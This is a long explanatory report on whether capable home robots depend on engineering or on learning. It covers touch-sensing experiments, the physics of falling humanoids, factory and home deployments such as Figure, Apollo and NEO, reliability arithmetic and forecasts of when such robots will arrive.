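Robot vacuum cleaners are the best evidence that consumer robots need only engineering progress. The floor is mostly flat, the dirt doesn't need to be grasped, and the robot can clean a missed patch the next day. But these robots' abilities have stayed narrow. The Belgian roboticist Bram Vanderborght notes that his can't get upstairs by itself, and that if he forgets to open a door, the room behind it stays dirty.

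More data wouldn't have turned these vacuum cleaners into general home robots, because a robot without an arm can't learn to pick things up. Goldberg's loop can therefore extend a robot's skills only within the limits of its hardware.

Driverless cars are a better example of the loop in which deployed robots collect data that improves them. Waymo's early cars relied on classical vision and motion planning, according to Vogt, and the company has been moving toward neural networks. Goldberg writes that the cars' data helped them learn related skills such as merging on highways, while remote operators help with unfamiliar situations.

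Vogt thinks Waymo's original approach was wrong in the long run, because nobody can keep a detailed 3D map of the whole planet up to date. He also points out that changing a system that has passed its safety tests brings new risk. Vogt ran a competitor to Waymo, and Goldberg's account of how Waymo combines its methods is second-hand, but both say that engineering got cars onto the road and learning became more important later.

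Even so, the cars only became better at driving. They also do their job while touching almost nothing, whereas most chores involve handling objects. The example supports starting with engineering and adding learning, but it offers little reason to think that progress in sorting parcels will lead to robots that can wash dishes.

### What would count against the view?

Laundry is a good test because it is common and companies have worked on it for years, mostly without success. In late 2026 the French start-up Gobano reported that its purpose-built robot had folded towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that it worked at 68% of a person's speed, so it did what a person would do in about 12 hours. This counts in favour of narrow engineering, but the robot only took white towels from a heap and folded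 them.

Vogt has described a much harder version. A buyer would tell a new robot that the clothes are in the bedroom, and it would wash them, fold them and put them away without further instructions. If a well-funded company spent five years on this with known methods and its robot still couldn't handle inside-out sleeves, that would be strong evidence against the engineering view. A robot that could do the job but cost too much or kept breaking down would be a different kind of failure, because on that view cost and durability are problems engineers still have to solve.

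The other kind of contrary evidence would be a general model that learned the chore without anyone working on it specifically. No model has clearly done this yet. Figure trained Helix 2.5 separately for each of its three chores, and the general models in the November humanoid test were still very poor at loading a dishwasher.

Generalist said in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model had reached production-level success on a broad range of skills (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026). Such a model would count against the engineering view only if it reached that level on a new household chore without new recordings or code for that chore.

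Choosing the chores in advance would help, because developers couldn't then pick the ones their model happens to do well. The roboticist Benjie Holson published one list of 15 manipulation tasks, the Humanoid Olympics, in September 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up*. If one general model did the household tasks on a list like that in unfamiliar homes, with no extra training for any of them, companies would no longer have to engineer a solution for each chore, though they would still have to make the robot cheap, safe and durable.

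## Are touch and the robot's body limits that better models cannot remove?

A better model can't measure a force that no sensor records, and it can't make a heavy robot fall gently. But in experiments from 2025 and 2026, the lack of touch sensors was less of a barrier than it had seemed. Robots did many delicate jobs without them, and some robots that had them used them badly. The danger from a falling humanoid is harder to remove with software, because most of it comes from the robot's weight and height.

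### Why touch might be different

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that humanoid companies are training their robots on the wrong data. He starts with machine learning's successes in turning speech into text, labelling pictures and producing language. In each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a form that suited learning, although people often say that the networks learned these skills from raw data.

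Speech software typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Engineers knew what to keep because telephone companies had already worked out how much they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. Image networks process neighbouring pixels together and detect the same patterns anywhere in a picture, a design inspired by studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Language was already recorded as writing, which people can read anywhere, at any time.

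People have never had a common way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to somebody else. A video of a person washing a glass shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed. Brooks therefore expects companies that rely on such videos, including Figure and Tesla, to fail at dexterity no matter how many they collect.

He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most policies go straight from what the robot senses to its next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

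His own list of successes suggests an objection. LLMs became fluent without experience of the things that words refer to, which many experts had expected them to need, so video may be enough for dexterity too. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an LLM learns from text and only has to produce text. A robot has to produce forces, which video doesn't contain, so it must learn about them from robot recordings, practice or sensors.

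### What a hand feels

Brooks cites videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden as evidence that people depend on touch. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In another, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes about four times as long. She could still feel forces through the rest of her hand and arm, so she had lost only part of her sense of touch.

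The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, while others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force. Biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch.

These facts show how people handle objects, but not how little sensing a robot could manage with. A manipulation researcher who signed his comment on the essay "Oliver" drew nearly the opposite lesson from the match videos. He noted that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet needed only about 20 more seconds to find another way, and would probably have become faster with practice.

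Oliver added that his team's robot hands can handle objects for long periods with no sensors at all, because the material gives under pressure. If a soft finger is two millimetres out of place, it presses a little harder on a glass, whereas a stiff finger may crack it. Good mechanical design can therefore replace some touch sensing, although Oliver agrees that dexterity will ultimately need sensing.

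### Getting by without touch

Brooks based part of his case on Benjie Holson, who had complained that robots lacked touch and fine finger control. Holson had also published the list of 15 Humanoid Olympics challenges, which he expected to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, with a robot that washed windows and spread peanut butter.

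Holson had thought that spreading and wiping needed force feedback, and that handling a key needed a hand with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. The robot did these tasks with cameras and two-fingered grippers. This is good evidence that people overestimate how many jobs need touch. But Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model for the challenges, and completing a challenge once doesn't show how reliably the robot can repeat it.

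*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a reply to Brooks on the blog It Can Think, explains how robots can partly replace touch. A camera near the gripper can show an object bending, or the inside of a cupboard that the head camera can't see. The tendons that move 1X's NEO humanoid also give force readings. Many other robots can estimate force from the electric current in their motors, which rises when a joint pushes against something.

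Brooks told a commenter that sensing in the motors isn't enough and that some has to be in the skin. That is plausible for light contact, because a force reading at the elbow also includes the arm's weight and the friction in its joints, which can easily hide the force of a fingertip brushing a glass.

People also steer robots through many tasks while feeling little or nothing, which can help show whether hardware is the limit. If a skilled operator can do a job using only the robot's cameras, its sensors and body are good enough for that job, and a policy that fails at it has a learning problem. If the operator can't do it either, a better model may not help. However, operators who can't feel a slip can't demonstrate how to respond to one. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* points out that reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the robot learns from its own sensors.

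### The same robot with and without touch

*Touch begins where vision ends* (2025) found that swiping a card requires touch, because the card hides the machine from the camera. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (November 2026) reported a much larger test, with 1,000 attempts on a physical arm. Yang, Tangri and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute trained the same small network on the same demonstrations, about 200 per task, and changed only its sensor inputs.

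Two pads on the gripper measured pressure at 512 points each, about half the number of receptors in one human fingertip. Every version of the policy also had two cameras that viewed the scene from further away. The table shows the number of successes in 60 attempts.

| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 13 | 30 | 49 | 43 |
| Insert a plug | 9 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
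| Wipe a whiteboard | 13 | 28 | 43 | 39 |

Adding a wrist camera produced about half as many extra successes as adding touch. The camera can therefore partly replace touch, but touch works better where the fingers or the bag hide the contact. With or without touch, the robot succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts to place a rigid block in a box. The team used one robot, one type of sensor and one training run per condition, so the exact gains may not carry over to other robots.

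The experiment also weakens Brooks's claim about preparing the data. Yang and colleagues turned each pad's readings into a small greyscale image and processed it with a network pretrained on photographs. This crude method nearly quadrupled success with the bag, so touch may not need the decades of groundwork that speech had.

Hands with many fingers can benefit from touch too. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two robot hands with 22 joints each on tasks such as opening a lock and extracting a card. A slower part of their network plans 16 movements, and a faster part uses touch to revise the plan every four movements. The robot can respond to a slip partway through the plan, when many VLAs would still be carrying out the old one. On six tasks, with 16 trials each, the system averaged 65% with touch and 42% without, counting partial credit for unfinished tasks.

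T-Rex's training results suggest that video is incomplete but very useful. The model learned first from 22,889 hours of video of people, with no touch data, and then from 100 hours of robot recordings with touch. Its average fell to 34% without the video and to 45% without the robot recordings. Recordings with touch made up less than half a percent of the total hours, so robot makers may not need touch data on the scale of the web.

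People can also record touch as they work. Brooks praised an early device of this kind from MIT, in which the wearer's glove moves a robot hand fitted with touch sensors. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a policy that learned partly from human touch data averaged 70% on five tasks, compared with 26% for a vision-only version. Each task had only ten attempts, but the difference is large. Brooks was right that touch data was scarce in 2025, but the shortage looks more like a gap in data collection than a permanent barrier.

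### Sensors that policies ignore

Adding touch doesn't always help. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two camera-only policies with two related policies that also had touch, giving each 30 attempts per task. The camera-only π0.5 tightened a screw with an Allen key 17 times, while FTP-1, a touch policy built on π0.5, did so three times. They threaded a nut equally often, and FTP-1 was slightly worse at plugging in a charger. FTP-1 had also been through extra training, so touch may not explain every difference, but it clearly wasn't enough to make FTP-1 better than π0.5 at these tasks.

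The sensors covered only the inner fingertips, so they missed collisions with the back of a finger. When the Allen key slipped in the gripper, the touch policies often misread the signal and stopped, as if the screw were already tight. The people who recorded the demonstrations had found the power socket's holes by touch, but no policy learned to do this.

*TacInno* (2026) suggests that some robot policies get little from their touch sensors. It replaced the touch readings of trained policies with a constant "no contact" signal in 100 simulated attempts at each task. FTP-1's success rate fell only from 94% to 80% at lifting a can, and rose from 61% to 77% at lifting a bottle. The paper's own policy fell from 88% to zero on the can. Greater reliance on touch does not necessarily mean better performance, since FTP-1 lifted the can more often than the paper's policy when all the sensors worked.

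If images are usually enough to predict the demonstrator's next movement, imitation learning may do little to teach the network what touch readings mean. Adding those readings carelessly can also make performance worse. In tests by Niu and colleagues, feeding touch data into π0.5 cut its average success rate across 12 tasks from 17% to 6%.

Ordinary tests may also miss the main benefit of touch. Xiang and colleagues trained the four policies on a doorknob that had to turn 60 degrees, then swapped in doors that looked identical but needed 72 or 80. One touch policy turned the knob further and still opened the 72-degree door 80% of the time and the 80-degree door 53% of the time. The success rates of the other three, including FTP-1, fell by about half on the first door and nearly to zero on the second. A home robot will meet many such differences that its cameras can't see. But touch didn't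 make even the best policy adaptable in general. All four failed every time with a knob five millimetres narrower, because they closed the gripper only to the old width.

General models can make good use of touch when given the readings. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Astra study 40 demonstrations of each task and write notes on what the contact meant. For a task that involved inserting a tube, for example, Astra noted that it should pull back and try another angle if the fingertips deformed more but the tube didn't advance. It inserted the tube in 99 of 100 simulated attempts with touch and 31 without. Its success rate across five tasks averaged 93.8%, close to the 96.2% of the best policy trained specifically on touch.

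This supports the view that stronger general models will learn robot control, since the team didn't retrain Astra. But without touch readings, Astra failed about two-thirds of the time, and a better model couldn't supply those readings itself. Physical robots also have problems that the simulator leaves out, such as pads that drift or wear. Astra also responds too slowly to catch a slipping glass, though it could probe a stuck tube.

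Touch might help even if a robot has it only during training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes policies that learned with touch and then used only cameras when they ran. They inserted a tube in 92% of simulated attempts, but in only 58% when the camera conditions changed.

### Why stand three metres away?

Brooks's safety argument doesn't depend on dexterity. People walk with springy muscles and tendons, while most humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to stay upright. When a robot begins to lose its balance, the motors pump energy into its legs. If it recovers, its legs get rid of that energy by pushing against the ground for a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs may still be swinging fast when they hit somebody. Brooks says that cutting the power at that point doesn't help, because the limbs are already moving.

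Small humanoids can give a misleading impression of this danger. If every length in a robot grows by a factor *s*, its volume grows by *s*³, and so does its mass if the materials stay the same. Moving its limbs at the same speed then takes *s*³ times as much energy:

1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as much for a robot 50% bigger

2³ = 8 times as much for a robot twice as big

Brooks adds that the increase could be larger than eightfold, because a robot twice as big may need proportionally thicker legs, which weigh more. A toppling robot releases energy equal to its mass times gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. If its proportions stay the same, its mass grows by *s*³ and that distance by *s*, so the energy grows by *s*⁴, or 16 times when the size doubles. A 7.5-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 42 centimetres up would release about 31 joules. A robot twice as tall would weigh 60 kilograms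 and release about 500 joules.

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He doesn't derive the number, but it is sensible. If a 1.7-metre robot falls without bending, its head lands 1.7 metres from its feet, and an outstretched arm or a stumble takes it further. He was once too close when Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, fell over. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in how they compare with walking robots, but that doesn't change the physics.

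*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* calls this a much stronger argument than the one about touch, and expects home robots to become lighter and softer in response. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, so a fall would release 250 joules, half as much energy as a 60-kilogram robot falling from the same height. Its soft covering spreads the force of a blow, and its tendon drives prevent sudden, violent movements. Still, its fall would release about eight times as much energy as the half-size robot's, and a light robot can't lift heavy things without tipping.

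Better software can make a robot fall less often and help it fall away from people, but it can't keep a two-legged robot standing when the power fails. A broad wheeled base can keep a robot upright without any software. A family sharing a kitchen with a humanoid can't fence it off as a factory can.

### What a bee does with a million neurons

If bodies matter so much, robots may not need huge models. Marshall and Barron (2025, first submitted in 2024) argue this in *Are transformers truly foundational for robotics?*, which criticises the use of transformers, the type of network behind LLMs and most VLAs. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons and probably fewer than half a billion connections between them, yet after about 20 minutes of practice flights around the hive it can fly several kilometres, gather food and find its way home.

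Marshall and Barron credit the structure of the bee's brain. Separate regions process smell and sight, and others use the pattern of polarised light in the sky as a compass. Each region needs little computation because it is suited to one kind of information. A transformer begins without such specialised parts and has to learn far more from data.

The 20 minutes do not include evolution, which Marshall and Barron describe as pretraining on a planetary scale over hundreds of millions of years. Nobody could repeat that on computers, but they argue that engineers can skip it by studying the finished brain. Marshall founded Opteran, which builds robot software inspired by insects, and owns shares in it. Barron advises the company unpaid.

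The bee shows that a finished controller can be small and still work robustly, but evolution found that controller through an enormous search. So a robot may not need a large controller, even if developing a small one requires large-scale training or requires engineers to copy what evolution found.

Robot models are also closer in size to a bee's brain than are the LLMs of 8 to 405 billion parameters that the paper compares it with. π0 has about 3.3 billion parameters, roughly seven times the number of connections in a bee's brain, and the network that Yang and colleagues trained has 57 million, about a ninth of the bee's number. These ratios are rough because a connection in a brain isn't equivalent to a parameter. But small networks can already learn single jobs, and robot makers mainly use larger ones to handle a wider range of tasks, such as recognising thousands of objects and following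 spoken requests.

A bee also weighs only about a tenth of a gram, so it can bump into a window and fly on. A humanoid that learned the same way would break itself or the window. Some of the bee's robustness therefore comes from its body. Copying its brain could greatly reduce the computation needed for navigation, but engineers would still need another source for most household skills, such as folding towels, because insects don't have them.

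### Sensing, mechanics or learning?

The obstacles support different sides of the dispute.

| Obstacle | Type | What would help | Whom it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers or objects hide the contact | Sensing | Touch pads and wrist cameras | People who see engineering as the main task |
| Touch sensors drift, wear out or miss the palm | Sensing and mechanics | Better hardware and calibration | The same |
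| Policies ignore or misread touch | Learning | Data with touch, practice, or a better model | People who favour robot data or general models |
| A falling humanoid can injure people | Mostly mechanics | Less weight, softer parts or wheels | People who see engineering as the main task |

Brooks argues that robots lack an ability and that finding it will take research. His position has less support than it seemed to have in 2025, because known sensors and ordinary networks have already produced large gains. But the failures in *ContactBench* are still hard to explain as a simple lack of parts, since the policies received the touch readings and didn't learn to use them.

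Brooks has suggested a good test of whether more data will fix that. People can reach into a bag without looking, tell several objects apart by feel and pull out the right one. Engineers could give a robot good touch sensors and train it on more and more recordings of such searches. If it still couldn't pick the right object from a set of unfamiliar ones, his case for a missing ability would be much stronger.

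## What do robots already at work and in homes show?

Factories use millions of robots that each do a single job, and consumers buy tens of millions more each year to vacuum rugs and mow lawns, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Humanoids and other robots meant for many jobs are at a much earlier stage. In late 2026, a few dozen were doing reasonably well-documented factory work, and the best-known home humanoid still relied on a remote operator.

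A deployment is good evidence that a robot can do a job, but weaker evidence of why. The robot may succeed because it runs a capable general model, because engineers arranged the workstation to suit it, or because a person takes over when it gets stuck. Few companies publish enough to show which explanation is right.

### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

The most prominent factory result of autumn 2026 came from a proof of concept. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a new VLA as Google DeepMind's most capable yet. Google, Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik had tried it on working car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

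Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put each one in the matching container. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the whole job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

Google hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000, the range would be about 95 to 97%.

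It is also unclear whether an attempt means one bracket or a full set. If a set has ten brackets, a robot that gets each one right 96% of the time would complete only 66% of sets without a mistake. To complete 96% of sets, it would have to get about 99.6% of brackets right.

Even then, 4% is a lot of failures for a factory. At one attempt a minute, the robot would fail every 25 minutes on average. That might be tolerable if a worker can put in the missing bracket, but not if the line has to stop.

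People had also chosen this job and prepared for it. WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* quotes a Mercedes-Benz board member on the importance of picking tasks that are "repetitive and hazardous". According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved performance, and that performance fell only slightly on the real lines.

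The same model's results varied widely on other jobs. In Google's own tests, it closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). An earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on these jobs. That is fast progress, but the 96% success rate applies only to brackets and doesn't measure factory work in general.

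### Humanoids that stayed at work

Figure has one of the longer factory records. Its Figure 02 humanoids handled more than 90,000 components at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and contributed to over 30,000 vehicles (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). That is about three parts per vehicle, so the robots' role was narrow.

The investment-research firm Sacra reports that 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots have since gone to the same plant. This larger follow-up deployment is better evidence that the robots are useful than a count of parts, although BMW may still be paying to experiment. Fox gives no failure rate, and the totals don't show how often people had to step in.

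Sacra also reports that Figure's first deployment revealed reliability problems, particularly in the forearm and wrist electronics. A better language model would not have fixed these problems, which led Figure to redesign the parts for its next robot.

Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit carries warehouse totes, has the longest commercial record in the field. Yet it sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and reported only $174,362 in revenue, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility's filing lists nine committed facilities, but customers have confirmed only one deployment, and the flagship customer has three robots.

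Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots to ship in 2027. That comes to $300,000 per robot, well over its entire revenue for the half-year. But the buyer has other ties to Agility, so the order is weak evidence of what an outsider would pay. Agility's low revenue shows that few companies were paying much for humanoid labour in early 2026. It doesn't prove that Digit works badly, since customers may be trying it at a discount.

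Another humanoid maker, UBTECH, said in its 2026 interim report that its VLA succeeded 75% of the time at a chain of industrial loading and unloading tasks in a laboratory, according to 虎嗅网's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026). A robot that fails a quarter of the time needs a person nearby, which removes much of the reason to buy it.

Warehouse robots that aren't designed to imitate people have got further. Ambi's parcel sorters are in routine use, and so are robots from the British company Dexory, which roll down warehouse aisles and scan racks up to 60 feet high for customers such as Maersk and DHL. Dexory's robots don't pick anything up, so they avoid the hardest part of robotics.

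Dexory's chief executive, Andrei Danescu, told Fortune, "It's really easy for people to pull a demo together." He would rather see a robot that has run at a hundred locations for a year or two (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). Danescu has an interest in that standard because his own robots come closer to meeting it, but it is a good standard, and no humanoid deployment described here comes near it.

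### Who buys humanoids?

Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that companies installed about 20,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. According to Nexithon Technologies, he told Bloomberg that a low number of thousands were actually working and that customers had bought most of the others for entertainment.

虎嗅网 reports that shipments then rose by nearly 300% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Less than a fifth of the robots went to production settings, while over 60% went to research and education. The article's summary doesn't include the source of the count or a definition of production, so these shares are best treated as approximate.

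In both accounts, which cover different periods, only a small minority of humanoids do productive work. The accounts differ on how the rest are used. Scientific American describes the humanoids of the Chinese company Unitree as mostly for research or demonstrations, which gives some support to the account that assigns research the larger share.

Shipments of humanoids are a poor measure of their ability, because a robot counts toward the total even if a laboratory bought it to study why it drops things.

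Investment is even less direct evidence. Lichtenberg cites figures from the data company Dealroom showing that venture capitalists had put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups in 2026 by late November, more than twice the record set in all of 2025. When Agility listed its shares on 5 November, the deal valued the company at $2.5 billion, or about 7,000 times its annualised first-half revenue. These sums show that investors expect humanoids to become useful, and some of the money will pay for data and computing that might make them so, but the sums don't show that humanoids can do the work now.

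### NEO and its operators

The clearest test of a home robot is whether people pay for it and keep using it. 1X's humanoid, NEO, is the closest thing on sale to a general-purpose home robot. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, according to Mielnik (2026), *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*.

Accounts conflict on whether any customers have received a NEO. Mielnik wrote in July that it would reach American homes at the end of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) describes it as already shipping to American homes, but on 9 October *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described it as available for pre-order. There seems to be no public count of deliveries.

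The sources agree more about NEO's reliance on human operators. Later in October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Mielnik had also expected operators to steer it at first, and noted that this raises doubts about privacy.

1X would struggle to provide constant remote control for $499 a month. If an operator costs $15 an hour, that covers about 33 hours a month, or little more than an hour a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. The subscription makes sense only if 1X limits how much customers use the operators, accepts a loss, or soon gets NEO to do most chores alone.

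Remote help can be useful in the meantime. Sacra's *Apptronik Apollo targets repetitive warehousing* notes that teleoperation can cover unusual cases and produce training data. Production staff at Mercedes-Benz in Berlin have taught Apollo by teleoperation. It could also work in homes, as long as customers know that someone may be watching through the robot's cameras.

NEO's hardware appears to be ahead of its software. Its tendon-driven hands sense touch, control their force and resist water, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores, according to Vargas (2026) in *Home robots can already walk*.

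### Figure's rented homes

Figure has published much better evidence about autonomy, but it comes from homes the company rented rather than the homes of paying customers. Its robots completed 56% of 420 attempts at tidying toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them.

To make the test fair, Figure scored the attempts blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). 腾讯科技 adds that Figure used one fixed version of the network for each chore and a new arrangement of objects for each attempt. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the objects hadn't appeared in the chore recordings.

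The videos are less informative than the counts. Figure released about four hours of footage, which probably leaves out many of the 420 attempts. Even if each had taken only a minute and a half, the length of one tidying run, together they would last more than ten hours. 智东西 reports that a person also handed the robot the basket in that run, a small task but one that an owner away at work couldn't do.

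A family would find 56% frustrating. Suppose it asked for all three chores every morning, and the robot did as well as it had in the test. It would finish all three on about one morning in six:

0.40 × 0.62 × 0.67 ≈ 0.17

Some failures would be minor, such as one toy left on the floor, but somebody would have to check the robot's work every day.

The main deployments and tests compare as follows.

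| Robot and place | Stage | Robots | Reported success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 on Mercedes-Benz lines | Proof of concept | Unclear | 96% | Autonomous, according to 凤凰网科技 |
| Figure 03 at BMW | In use | 40 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Digit at Agility's flagship customer | In use | 3 | Unclear | Unclear |
| UBTECH's loading tasks | Laboratory test | Unclear | 75% | Unclear |
| Figure 03 in rented homes | Company test | Unclear | 56% | Any safety intervention counted as a failure |
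| NEO | On sale | Unclear | Unclear | An operator steers it |

All the published success rates come from robots in tests, and robots in regular use have no comparable rate. Buyers need a success rate for a robot that is also in regular use.

### Thirty steps in a row

Reliability matters so much because small error rates add up over a long chore, as they would over the 61 actions of Figure's dishwasher demonstration. For thirty independent steps, with no recovery from errors:

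0.99^30 ≈ 0.74

0.999^30 ≈ 0.97

A robot that gets 99% of its steps right therefore fails about one job in four. At 99.9%, it fails about one in 34. The two robots would look almost identical in a short video, but only the second could work without somebody checking on it all the time.

Recovering from errors changes the sum. If a step goes wrong with probability *f*, and the robot puts right a share *r* of its errors, then for *n* steps

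chance of finishing = (1 − *f* × (1 − *r*))^*n*

| Errors the robot puts right | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| Half | 47% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Nine in ten | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |

Correcting 90% of a robot's errors is as useful as preventing 90% of them. For a chore like tidying, correcting them may also be easier. In one of Figure's videos, the robot failed to grasp the last object, then tried again from another angle and got it.

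The formula overstates how well the robot does in some ways, though. A robot can correct only the errors it notices, and it can't undo some of those, such as breaking a glass. Errors also tend to repeat. If the robot missed a glass because its cameras couldn't detect the rim, a second attempt from the same position will probably miss too. Recovery also takes time, which matters on a production line.

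A remote operator has the same effect in the formula as a robot that corrects itself. If a job has thirty steps and an operator fixes every error, a robot that gets 99% of steps right needs help about three times in every ten jobs. At 99.9%, it needs help about three times in every hundred jobs. Both robots finish every job, so the customer sees no difference in the result.

For the company, the difference is large. If a job takes ten minutes and each rescue takes two, one operator could cover at most about 16 of the first robots or 160 of the second. The numbers would be lower in practice because two robots sometimes need help at once. An operator who steers NEO through a whole chore can cover only one robot at a time.

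A home robot could complete 99% of its jobs and still do some of them unsafely, for example by knocking things about. 虎嗅网 describes a 2026 test called SafeVLA-Bench, in which some policies with high success rates at tabletop tasks completed 13 to 15% of them unsafely. In kitchen tasks, 36 to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

### Whom to credit

Figure's home test is unusually informative about the dispute because it isolated the effect of pretraining on human video. Without that pretraining, the success rate was only 9%, according to 爱范儿. Rescues are unlikely to explain the difference between the results with and without pretraining, since a safety intervention counted as a failure. The test is good evidence for large-scale training on movement data, but not for language models.

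At BMW, by contrast, the published lesson was about electronics, as you would expect if the remaining work is engineering. NEO fits that view less well. If an operator can do a chore through NEO's cameras and hands, its body is good enough for that chore, but it lacks a policy to control it. More robot data, a stronger general model or better hand-written software might supply one.

The Mercedes-Benz result fits nearly every position. People who favour general models can point to Google's Gemini, since the first Gemini Robotics models ran on the general model Gemini 2.0, according to WardsAuto. People who favour robot data can point to the weeks of further training, and engineers can point to the bins, the containers and the carefully chosen task. Google could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the robot's success rate before the further training, and by repeating the trial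 with the same robot data but an older Gemini model.

A robot can also perform one routine well and still lack flexibility. In BeTTER, an April 2026 experiment that 虎嗅网 describes, three robot models learned to do action A followed by B, and A followed by C. When the researchers asked for B followed by C, the models succeeded 5%, 15% and 0% of the time, although they had practised both actions. A factory robot that repeats the same sequence all day would not reveal this weakness, but a home robot soon would, because it has to combine actions in new orders.

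It would be most informative for robot companies to disclose how much work each new site takes. If engineers need as long to set up the tenth factory as the first, they are supplying most of the robot's ability. If setup time falls towards zero while remote help also falls, the model is supplying more of it. According to 虎嗅网, the industry still has no standard package of tasks that it can copy from one production line or customer to the next.

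## Why is the arrival of capable home robots so hard to date?

Forecasts for capable home robots range from two years to several decades, partly because people are predicting different things, such as a useful demonstration, a profitable product, or hands as good as a person's. Forecasters also disagree about when the same milestone will arrive, and recent test results don't settle this because extrapolating from different months can give very different dates.

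### What people are predicting

Two forecasts quoted in a Scientific American article on general-purpose humanoids may not refer to the same event. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke of "a few-years-away problem". That September, Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Huang's remark doesn't specify what would count as success. Brooks's forecast depends on profit, so he would still be right if a company staffed a factory with humanoids in 2030 but lost money on them.

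Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, expects much more from the robot. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he described giving it one long instruction (dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays, a check every Monday on what to buy) that it would follow for six months or a year. He first said that a robot that could run a house by itself would probably take fewer than ten years. When Patel pressed him for a single number, he gave a median estimate of five years, or about 2030. He hoped that a robot that does one useful job competently would take one or two years.

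Wang Xingxing, the founder of the humanoid maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that robots would have their "ChatGPT moment" in two to three years if progress is fast and in five to ten if it is slow. According to 虎嗅网, he meant that a robot could do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, following spoken or written instructions. If it failed at every task in the other 20% of places, it would complete only about 64% of tasks overall (0.8 × 0.8). Such a robot would be far more general than any current one, but still too unreliable to wash dishes unsupervised.

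Goldberg gives no date. He told 80,000 Hours that robotics doesn't yet have the ingredients for handling objects as people do, although Tesla and Nvidia say it does.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | March 2025 | No test given | A few years |
| Levine | 2025 | A robot that does one useful job for real customers | 2026 or 2027, he hoped |
| Levine | 2025 | A robot that runs a house by itself | About 2030 |
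| Brooks | September 2025 | A profitable deployment of humanoids with minimal dexterity | After September 2035 |
| Wang | August 2026 | 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places | 2028–29 if fast, 2031–36 if slow |

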